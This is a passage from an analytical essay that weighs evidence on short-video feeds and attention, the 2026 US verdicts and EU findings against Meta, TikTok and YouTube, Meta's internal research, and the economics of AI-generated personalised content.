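*Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions* (Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues, 2023) tested a much shorter exposure. Sixty people aged 19 to 34 judged whether strings of letters were real German words. Whenever the German word for blue, purple or green appeared, they had to remember to press a different key instead. Halfway through, they had a ten-minute break in which they either rested, scrolled through their own Twitter feed, or watched one YouTube video or their own TikTok feed.

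After the TikTok break, accuracy on the colour words fell from 80% to 49%, or about five more mistakes on the 16 colour words in each half. Accuracy didn't fall significantly in the other groups, and the TikTok group did as well as before at telling words from non-words. Chiossi and colleagues describe the TikTok group's performance on the colour words as only slightly better than guessing. That seems too harsh, since someone who had forgotten the instruction would press the ordinary key every time and score close to zero.

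This is a very large effect for ten minutes, and it was measured in about 15 people. The researchers also assigned people either to rest or to the app they already used most, so that everyone using an app had a personalised feed. The TikTok group was therefore made up of people who already used TikTok most. They didn't score significantly higher on questionnaires about social media addiction or absent-minded phone use, but they may have differed in other ways, such as how they react to being interrupted.

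*Context-switching in short-form videos* (Barton and Smyth, 2025) compared people who could switch between short videos as often as they liked with people whose switching was limited and people who watched no short videos. Memory for intentions got worse with unlimited switching and better with limited switching. It is hard to see why watching a few short videos would improve memory, and with 45 people in three groups, the improvement may be partly due to chance. Still, both experiments suggest that rapid switching between videos impairs memory. Both tested people straight after watching, so they don't show whether someone who watches TikTok every evening has a worse memory the next day.

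### What the correlations add

Surveys cover far more people and longer habits. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 studies of short-video use, with 98,299 participants. Heavier users did worse on measures of cognition, especially attention and inhibition. *Heavy Short Video Use Shows Clear Links to Weaker Focus* (2025), a summary of the review, puts those correlations at slightly weaker than −0.4. If both measures followed bell curves, a correlation of −0.4 would mean that about 63% of people with above-average use had below-average attention, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

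These studies measure "use" either as time spent on the apps or as scores on addiction-style questionnaires. The technology site Silicon Canals reports that time spent had only a weak link to cognition, while questionnaire scores had a much stronger one. If watching short videos weakened attention, time spent ought to have a stronger link. The questionnaires cover problems such as failing to cut down, which is close to poor inhibition, so some of the correlation may come from measuring the same weakness twice.

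*Smartphone Use During School Hours and Association With Cognitive Control in Youths* (Telzer and Burnell, 2026) found something similar using records from teenagers' phones. Those who picked up their phones more often at school did worse on a go/no-go task, but screen time had no detectable association with performance. The analysis included only about 30 teenagers, the result only just reached statistical significance, and some pickups may have been to check the time. Telzer and Burnell acknowledge that teenagers who struggle to control their attention may reach for their phones more.

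Reverse causation, in which poor attention leads to heavy social media use, could explain much of the evidence from surveys. A girl might struggle to follow lessons at nine, before she has any social media account, and at twelve scroll for three hours a day because homework bores her. A survey at twelve would record heavy use alongside poor attention, even if the scrolling had no effect on her attention.

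Repeated measurement can help because it shows which came first. With yearly data, researchers can estimate two equations:

next year's inattention = a × this year's inattention + b × this year's use

next year's use = c × this year's use + d × this year's inattention

If children like this girl explain the correlation, d should be positive and b should be zero. If social media makes children inattentive, b should be positive.

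Samson Nivins and colleagues followed 8,324 American children aged 9 to 14, whose parents reported on their attention each year for four years (*Research Tracks 8,324 U.S. Children, Identifying Social Media as a Risk Factor*, 2025). Their study, *Digital media, Genetics and Risk for ADHD Symptoms in Children*, announced by Karolinska Institutet (2025), found that children who used more social media gradually became more inattentive. It found no such link for television, videos or video games. Children who were already inattentive did not go on to use more social media, according to EMJ's *How Social Media Shapes Children's Attention Over Time*.

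This is the best evidence against the reverse explanation. The null results for television and games also count against lax parenting as the cause, since lax parents would presumably allow more of everything. But something else could still increase both social media use and inattention. A child who starts a new school may, in the same year, join group chats and face lessons that demand more organisation. Parents may also rate children as distractible because the children are always on their phones. And if a bad month at school leads to more scrolling within weeks, yearly surveys can get the order wrong. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) wrote that the data "indicated a causal effect", which goes too far. *Social Media, Not Gaming, Is Tied To Rising Attention Problems in Teens*, by Klingberg and Nivins, who co-wrote the study, says that social media "probably" increases inattention, but even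 that depends heavily on having ruled out other causes.

*Social Media Use Damages Children's Ability to Focus, Linked to ADHD* describes the effect on any one child as small, but reports that an extra hour of social media a day for everyone would in theory raise ADHD diagnoses by about 30%. Both can be true. Suppose that symptoms follow a bell curve and the worst 5% of children qualify for a diagnosis. If every child's symptoms worsened by 0.13 standard deviations, 6.5% would qualify, which is 30% more. This calculation assumes that the whole association is causal and that doctors diagnose by symptom score alone.

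### Ranking, short video or the phone itself

The evidence is strongest for the phone as a source of interruption. Castelo and colleagues removed most of what makes a phone distracting, and attention improved. In an Indian trial with close to 17,000 students, collecting phones in class raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations, according to *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance*, a summary from the University of Maine at Presque Isle. But grades can improve because lessons aren't interrupted, even if students don't get better at concentrating. A phone may also distract people just by being present. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* describes experiments in which people did worse on mental tasks when their phone was in the room, but later attempts to repeat the finding gave mixed results. Castelo and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found a small but real effect.

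There is some evidence that the short-video format briefly affects people's memory for what they intended to do, but very little evidence about its effect on lasting ability. The children's study doesn't isolate the format's effect, because its measure of social media combined TikTok with services such as Messenger, which is mainly for private messages. HealthDay's *Social Media Draining Kids' Ability To Concentrate, Study Argues* (2025) quotes Torkel Klingberg, the study's senior researcher, as blaming constant distraction by messages and notifications. A service with a chronological feed would also have messages and notifications.

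The case against ranking is the weakest of the three. Ranking seems to increase the time people spend on feeds, so it could contribute indirectly if that time does harm. But if rapid switching is what disrupts memory, better ranking might reduce the problem, because people have less reason to swipe away a video they like.

### Testing attention with ranking on and off

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the app and format the same, turning off personalised ranking for a random half of users, and then testing attention in both halves. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a trial close to this on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Researchers paid participants either to turn off personalisation or to stay off Douyin for four weeks. Those who had turned off personalisation used Douyin less afterwards and felt that they worked or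 studied more efficiently. Cognitive ability didn't change in either group.

This is evidence against a large, quick effect of personalised ranking, but not against a small one. The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the precision of the estimate, and "cognitive ability" is broader than attention. The plan for a second trial, Gao, Gao and colleagues' *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, includes a Stroop test and Raven's matrices (visual reasoning puzzles) before and after a four-week period that ended in January 2025, plus a weekly question about being unable to focus. Neither test measures sustained attention over several minutes, and the trial's results don't appear to be public.

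Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What TikTok Personalization Reveals About Human-AI Interaction*, also ran a two-week field experiment on personalisation, with 612 TikTok users in the European Union. They studied mental health, problematic use and political polarisation, but not attention. No study published in 2026 seems to have tested the effect of personalisation on attention in this way.

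A better trial would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,570 in each for a difference of 0.1, although testing everyone beforehand would reduce both numbers. It would also need to account for viewing time. People whose feed gets worse watch less of it, so their attention could improve because they watch less and not because the feed is no longer personalised. Fixing daily viewing time for some participants and leaving it free for others would separate the two effects. A further group could watch the same material as longer videos. PsyPost describes a study of learning that did much the same, cutting travel footage into five to seven clips with the same word count and facts as a ten-minute version.

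The timing of the tests also matters. A gradCPT taken immediately after viewing would pick up the kind of disruption that Chiossi and colleagues found. To detect a change in ability, researchers would have to test people in the morning, before they open the app and with their phones in another room, and again some weeks after the trial ends.

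## What courts and regulators have found

A court has to decide a case on the evidence available, but it can make a company hand over research that outside scientists never see. In 2026, two American trials ended in findings against Meta, and one of them also went against Google's YouTube. The European Commission accused both TikTok and Meta of breaking EU law. These bodies answered different questions and needed different amounts of proof.

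| Record | Question | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury, March | Did negligent design help to harm one woman? | More likely than not |
| Los Angeles jury, March | Did the companies act with malice, oppression or fraud? | Clear and convincing evidence |
| New Mexico jury, March | How many young users did Meta mislead about risks? | More likely than not |
| New Mexico judge, August | Does Meta contribute substantially to a public nuisance? | Weight of the evidence |
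| Settlement with 47 states, August | None | None |
| European Commission, February to November | Did the platforms properly assess and reduce risks? | The Commission's provisional view |

*What we're missing about the social media verdict*, by technosapiens, explains that the usual standard of proof in personal injury cases is "more likely than not". A juror who thinks it 55% likely that Instagram harmed someone should therefore find that it did, though most scientists would still consider the question open.

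### One woman's case in Los Angeles

The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M., is a 20-year-old Californian who started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). She said she had become addicted to social media and that it contributed to her anxiety and depression. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial, PBS News reported in *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*.

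The lawyers focused on design because of Section 230, a US law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The judge told jurors that they couldn't hold a company liable for "recommending any third-party content", according to AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*. The verdict therefore concerns features that keep people watching, not what the ranking selected for the plaintiff or whether her tastes changed.

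The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) required jurors to decide whether Meta's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." A substantial factor must contribute more than trivially to the harm, but it doesn't have to be the only or main cause. The jury answered yes for both Meta and its co-defendant, by ten votes to two according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial*. It also found that both companies had failed to warn users of the danger. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Daily Journal's *Beyond the warning label*.

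The jury assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility, Scientific American reported in *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* on damages let jurors divide responsibility only between Meta and YouTube, in shares that had to total 100%. The form had no line for K.G.M.'s family or the other apps she used, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how much of her troubles Instagram caused.

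Those other influences were central to the defence. Meta's lawyer pointed to K.G.M.'s difficulties at home and suggested that social media may have been a healthy outlet, according to the University of Sydney's *Meta and Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026). YouTube's lawyer said K.G.M.'s medical records never mentioned an addiction to YouTube.

The jury had to infer what difference Instagram made to K.G.M., because nobody could observe her growing up without it. According to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), which sent the case to trial, she testified that infinite scroll had harmed her and that autoplay had contributed to her addiction. An expert witness said such features could cause this kind of harm. This testimony may be enough to decide one person's claim, but it provides little evidence about the average user.

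After the verdict, Meta argued that K.G.M.'s addiction came from other people's messages, likes and photos, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June. She found substantial evidence that Meta's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

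The effects of design and content are hard to separate. Infinite scroll needs content to hold people's attention, but people might stop sooner if the same posts came in batches of twenty with a button to load more. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same ranked posts and adding the button for a random half. None of the field experiments on political feeds did this, so they aren't evidence for or against the jury's finding about infinite scroll.

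### New Mexico and the algorithm

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over sexual exploitation and damage to young people's mental health. In the first part of the trial, a jury found that Meta had broken a consumer protection law by misrepresenting its platforms' risks. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who would not have used a platform if Meta had properly informed them. They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, so the $375 million total reflects how many people Meta misled rather than how badly its platforms harmed them.

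In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in the second part of the case that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal category that also covers polluted rivers and smoky junkyards (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). He compared Meta's platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. Meta said it would appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026).

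The judge accepted health scientist Zachary Ward's estimates of how much harm social media does. Ward testified that 26% of New Mexico's young people with symptoms of depression would not have them without social media, and that the same was true of 40% of middle-school pupils with disordered eating.

Estimates like these depend on a comparison. Suppose 30 in 100 teenagers who use social media have symptoms of depression, compared with 22 in 100 otherwise similar teenagers who don't use it. The extra 8 are 27% of the 30. But social media caused those 8 cases only if the two groups would otherwise have had the same rate of symptoms. Ward used a 2023 survey and adjusted for the other influences it recorded, but a single survey can't show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. He also drew on published studies with stronger designs.

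Ward's figure for depression is large compared with the experimental results. If a quarter of teenagers have symptoms, and symptoms follow a bell curve, everyone's symptoms would have to improve by about 0.22 standard deviations to prevent 26% of cases. Staying off Facebook for five extra weeks improved adults' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations. Both figures could be right, because Ward was estimating the effect of all social media on teenagers, perhaps over years. But his estimate relies on the kind of comparison that experiments are meant to improve on.

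Ward's estimates also don't isolate Meta, let alone its ranking. In a 2024 survey cited in the ruling, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. The judge reduced the fund to reflect Meta's share of the market.

Meta's experts testified that studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. The judge thought this approach too restrictive and preferred to consider all the evidence together, including testimony from doctors and teachers. Even setting the percentages aside, he said, Meta's methods would very probably increase anxiety, depression and lack of sleep.

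His orders apply to users in New Mexico for five years. They changed some features and left others alone:

| Feature | Order |
|---|---|
| Notifications to under-18s | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, with exceptions such as messages from friends |
| Like counts for under-18s | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Time for under-18s | At most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined |
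| Recommended accounts | No under-18's account recommended to an adult who isn't already connected to it |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
| Ranking of content | No change |

The time limit works out to three hours a day, so it affects only heavy users. Some New Mexico teenagers are well above it, and Meta's data showed that the top 1% spent at least 290 minutes a day on Facebook alone.

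On ranking, the judge granted "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". He called the state's proposals "vague and aspirational" and thought they would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business. They would also have changed how Meta displays content, which he said would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

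Although the judge refused to order changes to how Meta ranks posts, he found that content recommendations can create "harmful feedback loops" and can combine with other features to encourage addictive use. His order also bars Meta from suggesting children's accounts to unconnected adults. He left the ranking alone because he saw no lawful and fair way to change it at one company while its competitors carried on as before.

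New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limit what the state can do to protect children, according to KANW (2026).

### A settlement and three preliminary findings

Later in August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, including time limits and pauses for minors, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The agreement ended another trial and settled claims by 47 states. A settlement isn't a finding. A company may pay because it expects to lose, but also to avoid years of litigation or an unpredictable jury, so the size of the payment is poor evidence of harm.

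The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that a feed harmed a particular person. A platform can break the law by failing to study a risk properly, even if the risk later turns out to be small.

In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. TikTok called the findings false and said it would challenge them. In July, the Commission also reached a preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook.

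The European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok in November directly concerns ranking. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Amnesty International recorded the same pattern in its audit accounts. The Commission's finding covers what the feed supplies and the risk this creates, but doesn't establish how many people became ill as a result.

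None of the three is a final decision. Companies can examine the Commission's evidence and reply before it decides, and if it confirms a breach, it can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. But the Commission is willing to challenge the ranking of content itself, which the New Mexico judge thought American law probably forbade.

### Whether a feed is a product or speech

Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta’s New Product Manager* (2026), objects that Judge Biedscheid heard experts disagree and simply chose the side he found more credible. Another judge might have chosen the other side. That is a fair description, although judges face the same choice in most cases about drugs or chemicals. Masnick goes too far in writing that the vast majority of the science contradicts the judge. The evidence is weaker than the ruling suggests, but it doesn't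 contradict the ruling. Some experiments found that people felt slightly better after leaving a platform, and researchers still disagree about whether "addiction" is the right word for overuse.

Masnick's other objection is that judges shouldn't design software, and that ordering or banning features can amount to compelling or suppressing speech. In a related argument in Los Angeles, Meta said that the case targeted its choices about how to organise and present other people's speech, and that the First Amendment protects those choices much as it protects a newspaper editor's.

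The plaintiffs answer that they aren't suing over anyone's speech. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately avoided suing Meta as a publisher and targeted the company's own conduct in designing its products. Judge Kuhl accepted a similar argument in Los Angeles. She reasoned that endless scroll affects how people use an app regardless of what the posts contain, so it isn't like an editor choosing what to publish.

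This answer is more convincing for midnight notifications than for ranking, because ranking means choosing what to show. Infinite scroll falls in between, and the two judges treated it differently. Kuhl let a jury hold the companies liable for it. Biedscheid ruled that Section 230 didn't block the state's claim as a whole, but he grouped infinite scroll with recommendations as a way of presenting content and declined to restrict either. The Los Angeles appeal may settle which of these features companies can be held liable for in California.

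The American cases and the experiments barely overlap. Researchers have switched ranking on and off and measured the effects. The Los Angeles jury could blame infinite scroll and autoplay but not recommendations, and the New Mexico judge changed notifications and like counts but not ranking. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told Huamani and Schuettler that it is unclear which features do most harm to children's mental health. She expects the evidence for each feature to look weaker when researchers test it alone, because the features work in combination. That is plausible, but it also means that a designer can't tell from a verdict on several features which one to remove.

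### What Meta's own research adds

The documents that came out in these cases show what Meta's staff knew and intended, which no outside experiment can measure. The New Mexico ruling quotes a May 2020 presentation, "Teen Fundamentals", which drew on nearly 80 of the company's own studies. "Teen Fundamentals" says that "approval and acceptance are huge rewards for teens", and that notifications, comments and likes encourage teenagers to keep coming back. It also says that teenagers' attraction to novelty and reward makes them "very vulnerable", because the part of the brain that would restrain it hasn't matured.

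Other documents concern overuse. Witnesses described an internal report from 2018 that called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like". In August 2022, Meta's researchers reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours when most people are asleep. The company therefore had evidence that overuse was common among its teenage users, although neither figure is a rate of addiction and some teenagers may open Instagram at night because they have insomnia.

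The document most relevant to ranking is a June 2023 presentation in which Meta's researchers wrote that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". So the ranking score for teenagers relied especially heavily on predicted reactions, even though Meta had told its staff three years earlier how vulnerable teenagers are to social rewards. Arvind Narayanan, who testified as an expert on these algorithms, said that Meta commonly judged changes by very short experiments, which can miss slow changes in users.

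An internal test from June 2019 looked at adults who had approached children inappropriately on Instagram, and found that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, including when the interest is little girls. This is evidence that the recommender served an interest these adults already had. It doesn't suggest that Instagram gave them the interest, and none of the documents quoted in the ruling reports a measured change in anyone's tastes.

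Mark Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles that the plaintiff's lawyers had mischaracterised the documents they showed him. Lawyers choose documents that help their side. He also said, "I'm not trying to maximise the amount of time people spend every month." The Law Society of Ireland cites press reports of internal messages from 2015 that set goals for user engagement. Zuckerberg's statement and those reports could both be true if the goals later changed, although Narayanan writes that Meta's algorithms still maximise engagement for all users, including teenagers.

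The Los Angeles jury also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. That finding required clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the jury used for causation. In California, malice includes knowingly disregarding people's safety, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that either company wanted to hurt K.G.M.

These records are therefore much better evidence of what companies knew and intended than of the size of any effect. A company can also be wrong about its own product. One slide in the 2020 presentation has an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another from there to "Less Time Spent". The slide is good evidence of why Meta's staff might have wanted to keep sending notifications. But when Facebook tested sending people fewer, app use fell at first and then recovered over about a year.

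## What changes when content is generated for each viewer

The feeds in those cases selected from posts that people had decided to make. On 29 July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook and Instagram already draw on posts from friends, followed accounts and creators the viewer doesn't follow. He said Meta's new image and video generators would add "a whole new and nearly infinite universe of personalized content" (Meta, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026).

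He had been moving toward this since October 2024, when he spoke about AI-made posts (Fortune, 2024). On the October 2025 call, he described such posts as another huge body of content (Meta, 2025). By January 2026, he was predicting that people would open Meta's apps and find an AI that could "generate great personalized content for you" (Fortune, 2026).

### Who makes the content, and what learns from the reactions

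"Generated content" covers three arrangements, and they differ in how directly viewers' reactions shape what gets made.

In AI-assisted posting, a person describes what they want, a model makes it, the person posts it, and a ranker decides who sees it. Meta built its video feed Vibes and its games app Pocket for this, and OpenAI built Sora for it. People who post AI pictures on Facebook in bulk for money use the same process. Viewers' reactions change the content only when the person posting notices them and tries something else.

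In a generate-and-select system, software makes many versions of an item, and a predictor picks the one that a particular viewer seems most likely to react to. Viewers' reactions improve the predictor but don't change the generator, so it keeps producing a similar range of versions. Meta's advertising system is close to this design.

In closed-loop generation, viewers' reactions also adjust the generator, so later versions build on what worked earlier without anyone having to identify what that was. Advertising is the most likely place to find this, because advertisers already measure how each version performs. It is unclear from Meta's July account of its ad tools whether they work this way.

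In July, Zuckerberg still spoke of generating ordinary posts as something Meta would do in the future, and three months later investors heard mostly about Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in August and that shares its name with the generators. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the agent. According to the abridged Chinese translation of the October call in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), time per user on Instagram was at a record because of better relevance, personalisation and freshness. One change to relevance raised viewing of Reels, Instagram's short videos, by more than 4%. Meta was evidently still increasing use considerably by choosing better among posts it already had.

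### Vibes and Sora

Meta launched Vibes in September 2025 inside its Meta AI app. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) describes it as a feed of only AI clips, which people could scroll through, remix and share. OpenAI's Sora app, released the same month, let people insert themselves into the videos.

Vibes and Sora suited different people. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* divides users into the 90% who watch, the 9% who edit or share and the 1% who create, and matches Vibes to the watchers and Sora to the editors. Its writer found Vibes compelling and soon tired of Sora, though that is one person's impression.

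In *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), OpenAI published the principles behind its ranking, which few companies do. It said the feed would favour "creativity and active participation, not passive scrolling", and would rank posts from people the user had a connection with above posts from strangers. To predict what a user might like to see and build on, the system used likes, comments, views, remixes, requests to see less of something and, unless the user objected, their ChatGPT history. OpenAI could remove low-quality posts whose main purpose was to bait people into engaging.

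Remixes are a different target from watch time, but a ranker that rewards them would presumably favour clips that are easy to imitate, such as jokes with one replaceable word, over original ones. The policy also lists ordinary engagement signals without giving their weights, so outsiders can't tell how far the feed differed from its rivals.

OpenAI's video app Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store, but Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that downloads had fallen 45% by January. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that daily users peaked at about a million, then fell to less than half of that. OpenAI announced in March that it would close the app, and it became unavailable on 26 April. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion, but the deal ended without any money changing hands.

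Sora's closure is weak evidence that people don't want to watch generated video. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, OpenAI cited its growing demand for computing power, and it reportedly moved Sora's share to a new model for coding and business products. Sacra's *Why Sora failed*, an investor research report, adds that people mostly watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok, which they already used. A new app can fail because its users have few friends on it, even if they like the videos.

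Meta's figures for Vibes are no better as a guide to demand. PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* reported that by late October 2025 people had made 20 billion images with Meta's tools, and media creation had risen more than tenfold. Meta later said that the amount of content people generated in the Meta AI app had tripled over the year to the fourth quarter. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* called this a little misleading, because the app had no simple way to make such videos until Vibes arrived in September. All of these figures also count what people made, so a person who generates thirty pictures adds thirty to the total even if nobody else looks at them.

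In February 2026, Meta was testing Vibes as a standalone app. In his prepared remarks in July, Zuckerberg didn't mention Vibes and instead linked the promise of personalised content to the new Muse generators. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* says that the image model draws on Instagram for social context, so it can use the platform's information about the people involved.

Meta has extended AI-assisted posting to games. In its Pocket app, people describe a small game or interactive scene and AI writes the code. *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the results appear in a social feed, respond to touch and can use the camera. *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the app was available nationwide by August. Pocket came from the team behind another app, Gizmo. Meta had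 hired the team in March, and Gizmo closed the day Pocket opened.

### One advertisement in many versions

Advertising has gone further than any of these apps because a shop selling running shoes will usually accept whichever picture sells more of them, while a film-maker may care how a film looks.

In July, Meta said more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of its AI tools for making ads, and use of image generation had more than doubled in a quarter. Its latest tool helps advertisers "translate real performance signals into their next creative decision". Zuckerberg added that the new image model can analyse images, improve its own work and produce better variations from an advertiser's instructions.

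Suppose the shoe shop generates 40 pictures, some on a forest trail and some in a gym. Meta's ad system shows each person the picture it predicts will work best on them. After a week, pictures of runners on trails have sold the most shoes, so the shop asks for 40 more of those. Viewers' reactions have now changed the content, although a person still read the results and gave the instruction. If software did both, the loop would run without human decisions. If the software also retrained the image model on the sales data, this would be fully closed-loop generation.

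The 9 million figure includes any business that used at least one tool, which might mean retouching a single photograph. Meta also reported other gains, such as 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions (purchases and similar actions) on Facebook, but those came from better models of users and better ranking. An Indian clothing brand's 13% rise in purchases came from automating how it set up campaigns. None of these results isolates the effect of generating the pictures.

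Prediction is important here because nobody has reacted yet to a newly generated item. When software makes a picture for one person, the system has to predict that person's reaction from the picture's content.

Meta has been building this ability for its ordinary feeds. Earlier in 2026, Instagram began using a language model to read every public Reels and Feed post and record features ranging from its topic to its tone. On the October call, Meta described a "generative retrieval" system on Facebook that tags posts by meaning and can find promising ones before many people have reacted to them. It handled about half of Facebook's Reels traffic and raised viewing time by 1%. Despite its name, the system generates a list of candidate posts, not the posts themselves. The "Meta Generative Recommender" also works with existing content, predicting the best ad for each person. But software that can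 judge a new post from its content could also judge a generated one.

### How much choice is worth

A generate-and-select system can gain by producing more versions, because a larger batch is more likely to include an exceptional one. If the appeal of different versions to one viewer follows a bell curve, the best of 100 should be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9.

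No system knows in advance which version is best, so it picks the one with the highest predicted appeal. If r is the correlation between predicted and true appeal, then

expected gain = r × expected highest of n versions

True appeal equals the predicted appeal times r, the correlation between the two, plus an error that averages zero whichever version the predictor picks. With a correlation of 0.5, the system therefore gets half of what a perfect predictor would.

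| Versions | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 |

The top row would roughly describe Upworthy's experiments, which tested about four headlines each, if the tests had always identified the best one. Beyond that, the gain from each additional version falls quickly. With the weaker predictor, choosing from 100 versions gains 1.25 standard deviations, and increasing the number to a million adds only 1.18 more. A perfect predictor choosing from 100 versions does better than the weaker one choosing from a million. With 100 versions, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as increasing the number of versions to about 450.

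The "nearly infinite" part of Zuckerberg's promise therefore matters less than "personalized", which would also explain why both companies wanted to know more about their users. Sora could draw on people's ChatGPT conversations, and people who use Meta's Muse agent can connect it to Meta's other apps to personalise their content and ads. Someone who asks an agent to plan a camping trip gives it information that weeks of tapping on posts might not reveal.

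A correlation of 0.5 may well be too high for one viewer and one clip, because so few recommended posts draw a reaction that individual reactions are hard to predict. A platform can't avoid this problem by testing every version directly. Upworthy's headlines got about 3,800 views each, so at that rate 10,000 versions would need 38 million views. A global brand might get that many, but a small shop couldn't, and a single viewer couldn't supply them.

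The gain also depends on the size of the standard deviation. Suppose people watch the versions of a clip for 10 seconds on average. If the standard deviation is 4 seconds, they would watch the weaker predictor's pick from 100 versions for about 15 seconds. If the versions are nearly identical and the standard deviation is half a second, they would watch its pick for about 10.6 seconds.

Generation may add little to a feed that already has billions of posts. If their appeal followed the same curve, the best of a billion would lie about 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and adding a million generated posts of the same average quality would barely raise that maximum. Generation should therefore help most where little content exists, as with a shoe that has three photographs or a hobby that few creators cover. This would explain why generated content came to advertising first. It also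 gives some reason to doubt that generated clips would transform a football fan's feed.

Closed-loop generation avoids this limit because it raises the average appeal of each new batch. Suppose a system makes 100 versions, keeps the 10 with the highest predicted appeal and adjusts the generator so that the next batch centres on those. The gain can be estimated with much the same calculation that animal breeders use. The top tenth of a bell curve averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so if the correlation between predicted and actual appeal is 0.5, each round raises average appeal by about 0.88 standard deviations. Three rounds use 300 versions and raise it by 2.6, more than the weaker predictor gains by choosing among a million versions.

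The calculation holds only if each batch is as varied as the last and the predictor stays as accurate, and neither is likely to remain true for long. If the predictor slightly overrates shocked faces, the error does little harm among 100 ordinary thumbnails, because only a few show one. A generator that learns from the predictor's scores would put a shocked face in every thumbnail, and the predictor would then be scoring pictures unlike those it was trained on. New data on viewers' reactions can correct the error, but only after people have seen the thumbnails.

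### What generation takes away

All of this assumes that the viewer's taste is fixed. A generator could also make taste easier to change, because a recommender can only show people things that already exist. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, people move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. Suppose a user's taste and some target lie 120° apart. The user's affinity for the target, which is the cosine of that angle, is −0.5, so showing them the target pushes them further away. But an item halfway between has an affinity of 0.5 with both. If the system shows that item first, the user moves towards it and then finds the target appealing. A catalogue may not contain the halfway item, but a generator can make it. Nobody has shown that people follow this rule, but in any model where taste moves in small steps, a system that can generate the item needed for each step has more power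 to change taste than one limited to existing items.

A finite stock of content also limits how narrow a feed can become. Someone who keeps wanting more videos about restoring one model of 1970s tractor will run out of them, and the feed will have to show something else. This limit is weaker for the subjects that worry people most. TikTok had no shortage of sad videos to show Amnesty International's audit accounts.

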